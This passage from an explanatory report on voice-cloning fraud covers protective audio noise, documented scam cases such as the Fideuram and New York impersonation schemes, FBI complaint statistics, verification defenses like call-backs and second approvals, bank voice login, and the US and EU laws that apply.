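A bigger weakness is that the main experiment did not test instant cloning. Its five systems trained at length on many sentences from one speaker, whereas most current services work from a few seconds of speech. The closest test used a voice converter, which changes the voice in an existing recording to match a single short reference. SpeechShield barely hindered the converter, with a similarity score of 0.79. When Liu and colleagues added a term that pushes the recording's speaker embedding away from the real one, the score dropped to 0.19. They leave that version to later work, and it is unclear how well the added protection would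 survive cleaning.

The noise is also strong, about 1.8 times as powerful as the speech by the team's own measure, while AudioSeal's watermark is hundreds of times weaker than the speech it marks. Some of the measured difference may be inaudible, because SpeechShield rebuilds the whole recording, which can shift the sound wave without changing how it sounds. But software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the protected audio only 2.1 for naturalness, compared with 3.2 for the random-noise baseline. A weaker setting raised the rating to 2.5 but made the protection less effective, raising the clones' similarity to the speaker from 0.11 to 0.24.

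Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, confines the noise to places where louder speech hides it, to improve sound quality. The method matched or beat earlier protections on several cloning systems, produced substantially better-sounding audio and ran up to 45 times as fast.

Protective noise helps only people who add it in advance, and only on recordings they control. It does nothing for an old interview, a video that a friend posts or a call that the scammer records himself. The noise must also resist removal, because a scammer whose clone comes out as gibberish will know that something is wrong and can clean the file or look for another. A developer can improve the noise in future recordings, but a clip that somebody saved today has to withstand every cloning system and cleaning program that comes later.

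## Reported scams, and the checks and laws outside the model

Unlearning and protective noise can only make a clone harder to produce. If a scammer gets one anyway, the remaining defenses are the victim's own checks, the rules of banks and employers, and the law. Case reports show how these defenses fail, though many don't establish whether the scammer used a cloned voice.

### Five cases

In the best-documented case, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in a voice like Joe Biden's two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. The calls urged them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, fined him $6 million for the false caller ID, which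 showed a local Democrat's number. The phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in 2025.

The largest single loss was at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, describes what happened in February 2026:

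1. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad and mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from paying directly.
2. A man then phoned, claiming to be the head of an international law firm's Italian office. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized the voice.
3. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details.
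4. The chairman asked his finance director to start the transfers, which came to €95 million.

Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that the authorities recovered about €53 million and some €36 million is still missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained.

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men who they allege took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the men targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee received an email from the supposed chief executive asking for help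 with a confidential deal, and a phone or video call that imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee then had to contact a supposed lawyer, who gave the payment instructions.

The charges are allegations, and extradition requests for all three men are pending. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' release does not name the software. It gives individual losses for only six victims, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Together they lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

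The kidnapping hoax in which a mother wired $5,400 took place in Martinez, California, in May 2026. The call came from an unknown number, and she followed instructions for five hours (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*).

In October a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail about a supposed arrest warrant. Cole (2026) reports in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that scammers had cloned Steve Moser's voice and used his picture. The article gives the title of sheriff to both Moser and Chris Blackmon, who described the scam to a local news outlet, so Moser may hold another rank in the office. Cole also mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania, but those reports do not explicitly refer to voice cloning.

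| Case | Voice imitated | Money lost | Reason to think it was a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Joe Biden | None | Recordings, and an admission by the man who ordered the calls |
| Fideuram | A lawyer the victim knew | €95 million sent, about €36 million still missing | Unnamed sources and a newspaper's account of the investigation |
| New York indictment | Executives and lawyers | About $129 million | Prosecutors' allegation |
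| Martinez | The victim's daughter | $5,400 | The mother recognized the voice |
| Osceola County | Steve Moser | None reported | The sheriff's statement about a voicemail |

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI in any form, with losses of $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses. News stories about cloned voices often cite the complaint count, which isn't limited to voice cloning.

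The FBI does not count voice cloning separately. It describes cloned or imitated voices in four kinds of fraud, but its total for each kind also includes other uses of AI, such as chatbot-written messages and fake videos.

| Type of fraud | How scammers may use voices | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Fake endorsements by celebrities and executives | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
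| Business email compromise | Requests for wire payments | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | A relative in distress | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | Online job interviews | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses. Victims lost over $5 million to "distress scams", the category closest to the family-emergency scam. This figure doesn't measure losses to voice cloning specifically, because a scammer can pose as a crying grandchild without any software. The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses.

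The New York indictment suggests that the figure for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments, is far too low. One group allegedly took more than four times what all businesses reported losing to the AI version of this fraud in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the alleged scheme ran for more than a year and a half and some of its victims were outside the United States.

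Surveys give much larger numbers. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost a total of about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Respondents linked 12% of the scams to AI or a deepfake. If that share applied to all 15 million people, about 1.8 million would have experienced an AI scam, or about 80 people for every FBI complaint that mentioned AI.

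### What victims can know about the voice

Both counts depend on what victims noticed. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats $893 million as a minimum because many people never realize that a scammer used AI. But victims can also blame AI wrongly. A victim who has read about voice cloning may assume the scammer used it, and because most victims do not record their calls, investigators usually have no audio to test.

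If scam victims judge voices only as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study, their reports would be a poor measure of how often scammers use clones. Those listeners labeled 61% of clones and 33% of real voices as synthetic. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to phone scams and 50 of them heard a clone. About 30 would correctly report a clone and 310 would wrongly report one, so the reports would put cloning at 34% of cases instead of 5%. If 900 had heard a clone, the reports would put it at 58% instead of 90%. Victims who are not asked about AI may never mention it, which would lower both reported shares.

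The mother in Martinez may well have heard a clone, but kidnapping hoaxes are older than voice cloning. In 2017 the FBI described callers who played a recording of a screaming woman, waited for the frightened parent to call out a child's name, and then repeated it. The parent in such a call does much of the identifying herself. No published listening test has measured how often people mistake a stranger's crying for a relative's.

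The Florida voicemail could be tested, because the victim has a copy. Phone compression and a scammer's background noise would still weaken the result.

### Calling back

The most common advice is to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. Huffman (2026) gives this advice in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, after a November warning from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about cloned voices of relatives. None of these sources measures how many people who call back avoid a loss.

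The cases support phoning the supposed speaker to check. In Martinez the hoax ended when the mother phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day. The caller had told the mother not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her, probably to prevent that call. Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer whose voice he thought he heard, so phoning the lawyer would probably have exposed the fraud before any money moved.

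Calling back to check a request works only if the number comes from somewhere other than the suspicious message. In the New York case, the supposed chief executive sent employees to a lawyer who was one of the scammers, so an employee who phoned him for reassurance would have been doing what the scammers wanted. An employee who looked up the law firm's main number and called it would have reached the real firm.

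SecureWorld argues that calling even a "known" number is no longer reliable, but gives no evidence. A call-back could fail if a criminal had taken over the phone number, a fraud known as SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. The fraud is rare enough that a call-back should still expose most impostors.

The closest thing to a measured result comes from a different fraud, cryptocurrency investment scams. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims while the scams were under way, and 78% had not known they were being cheated. The bureau estimates that this saved $225.8 million, or about $60,000 a person. Contact from outside can evidently stop a scam, but these frauds run for weeks and a fake kidnapping lasts hours, which leaves less time to intervene.

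### Code words

Participants in the staged scam calls proposed a family code word, and Hyun recommends one in Arshad's article. Nobody appears to have tested whether families remember the word months later or ask for it when frightened.

A code word works only if the victim can question the person who is supposed to know it, as in a call where a "grandson" asks for bail money. In Martinez, the daughter's voice apologized and cut off, and the man did all the talking after that. He could have refused to put her back on the line, as a real kidnapper might, so the mother would have learned little from not hearing the code word. Having somebody else phone the daughter would have shown that she had not been kidnapped.

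### Second approvals and slower payments

Companies can require two people to approve a large payment. At Fideuram, the chairman gave the instruction and the finance director started the transfers, so at least two people took part. The available accounts do not show whether the director checked anything independently.

A second approver adds protection only by checking separately, as with two safeguards on a cloning service. If the second only confirms that the first gave the order, every fraud that fooled the first will get through. The New York prosecutors say one defendant kept a handwritten script with language to discourage employees from discussing the deal with colleagues. Scammers evidently see a second opinion as a threat, but this evidence is indirect and does not show how many frauds are stopped by requiring a second approver.

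There is better support for delaying payments. Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after paying and alerted banks abroad, and according to Il Post a Chinese bank returned €40 million immediately. The missing money had already been converted into cryptocurrency. Holding the first large transfer to a new payee for a day would give a company time to find the mistake before the money left.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers up to £85,000 when they are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. Victims do not have to prove that the voice was cloned. The rule does not cover international transfers. Banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours.

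### Voice login at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. A BBC reporter's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check in 2017, and in 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. OpenAI recommended in 2024 that banks phase out voice login. Some institutions still accepted it in July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that "crazy" at a Federal Reserve conference. There seems to be no public count of banks that have dropped it since.

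Laboratory results suggest that cloned voices could get past a bank's voice check. At its balanced threshold, one of the best speaker models that Tang and Groh tested would accept about 97% of clones. A bank could add a detector, and the best all-round one in Microsoft's staged calls caught between 76% and 88% of synthetic voices, depending on how the caller played them. With both checks, a clone would still get through on 11% to 23% of attempts. If each attempt were independent and the bank did not lock the account, a caller who tried three times would get through at least once 30% to 54% of the time.

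These figures are only a rough guide because they combine two experiments that used different clones. Still, they suggest that a bank could accept a matching voice for checking a balance but should require something else, such as confirmation in its app, before moving money.

### Whom the laws bind

No US federal law covers voice cloning as a whole. The rules in force in December 2026 apply to different people, and only some of those rules cover a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

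| Law | Whom it binds | Someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and identity theft laws | The scammer | Covered, whatever the software |
| US robocall law | The caller | Covered if the call uses an artificial voice without consent |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People who publish a voice without permission, and suppliers of tools made mainly for that | Covered if they publish the clone; doubtful for one private call |
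| NO FAKES Act (proposed) | Similar, plus online platforms | Not yet law |
| EU marking duty | Providers of AI systems | The user can remove the mark |
| EU disclosure duty | Professional users of deepfakes | Covered on paper |

**Callers.** The New York defendants face charges of wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. None of these charges requires prosecutors to show which model produced a voice. Impersonating a police officer, as in the Osceola voicemail, is a felony in Florida whether the voice is human or synthetic.

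The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that judges in these lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could disagree about AI voices. A 2024 FTC rule forbids impersonating businesses and government agencies, but as adopted it does not cover a caller who pretends to be a relative.

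Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, not only celebrities', and covers simulations. But its ban on unauthorized use concerns making a voice available to the public, and a court might not count a scam call to one person as public. California and New York have narrower laws, mainly about performers' contracts and the voices of dead performers.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would create a national right to control digital copies of one's voice and likeness. It would require platforms to take down unauthorized copies after a complaint. The current version will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

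**Services and model makers.** Tennessee's law also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice without permission. The NO FAKES bill has a similar clause, limited to products designed mainly to copy specific people. The maker of a general cloning model such as Chatterbox probably wouldn't be covered by either, because the model has many lawful uses, but someone who published a model trained to imitate one singer might be.

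In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Professional users must disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but a deal that EU negotiators reached in May gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

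The Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. A developer can still argue that published weights are only a model, which becomes a system when somebody adds the code to run it. The duty to add a mark would then fall on whoever builds the system, and a scammer building one at home will not add one.

California has gone further by regulating the sites that distribute models. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act bars sites that offer models for download from knowingly providing generators that don't add the hidden disclosures described in the Act. This could push developers to include watermarking by default, but it would not affect users who already have a copy or who edit the code.
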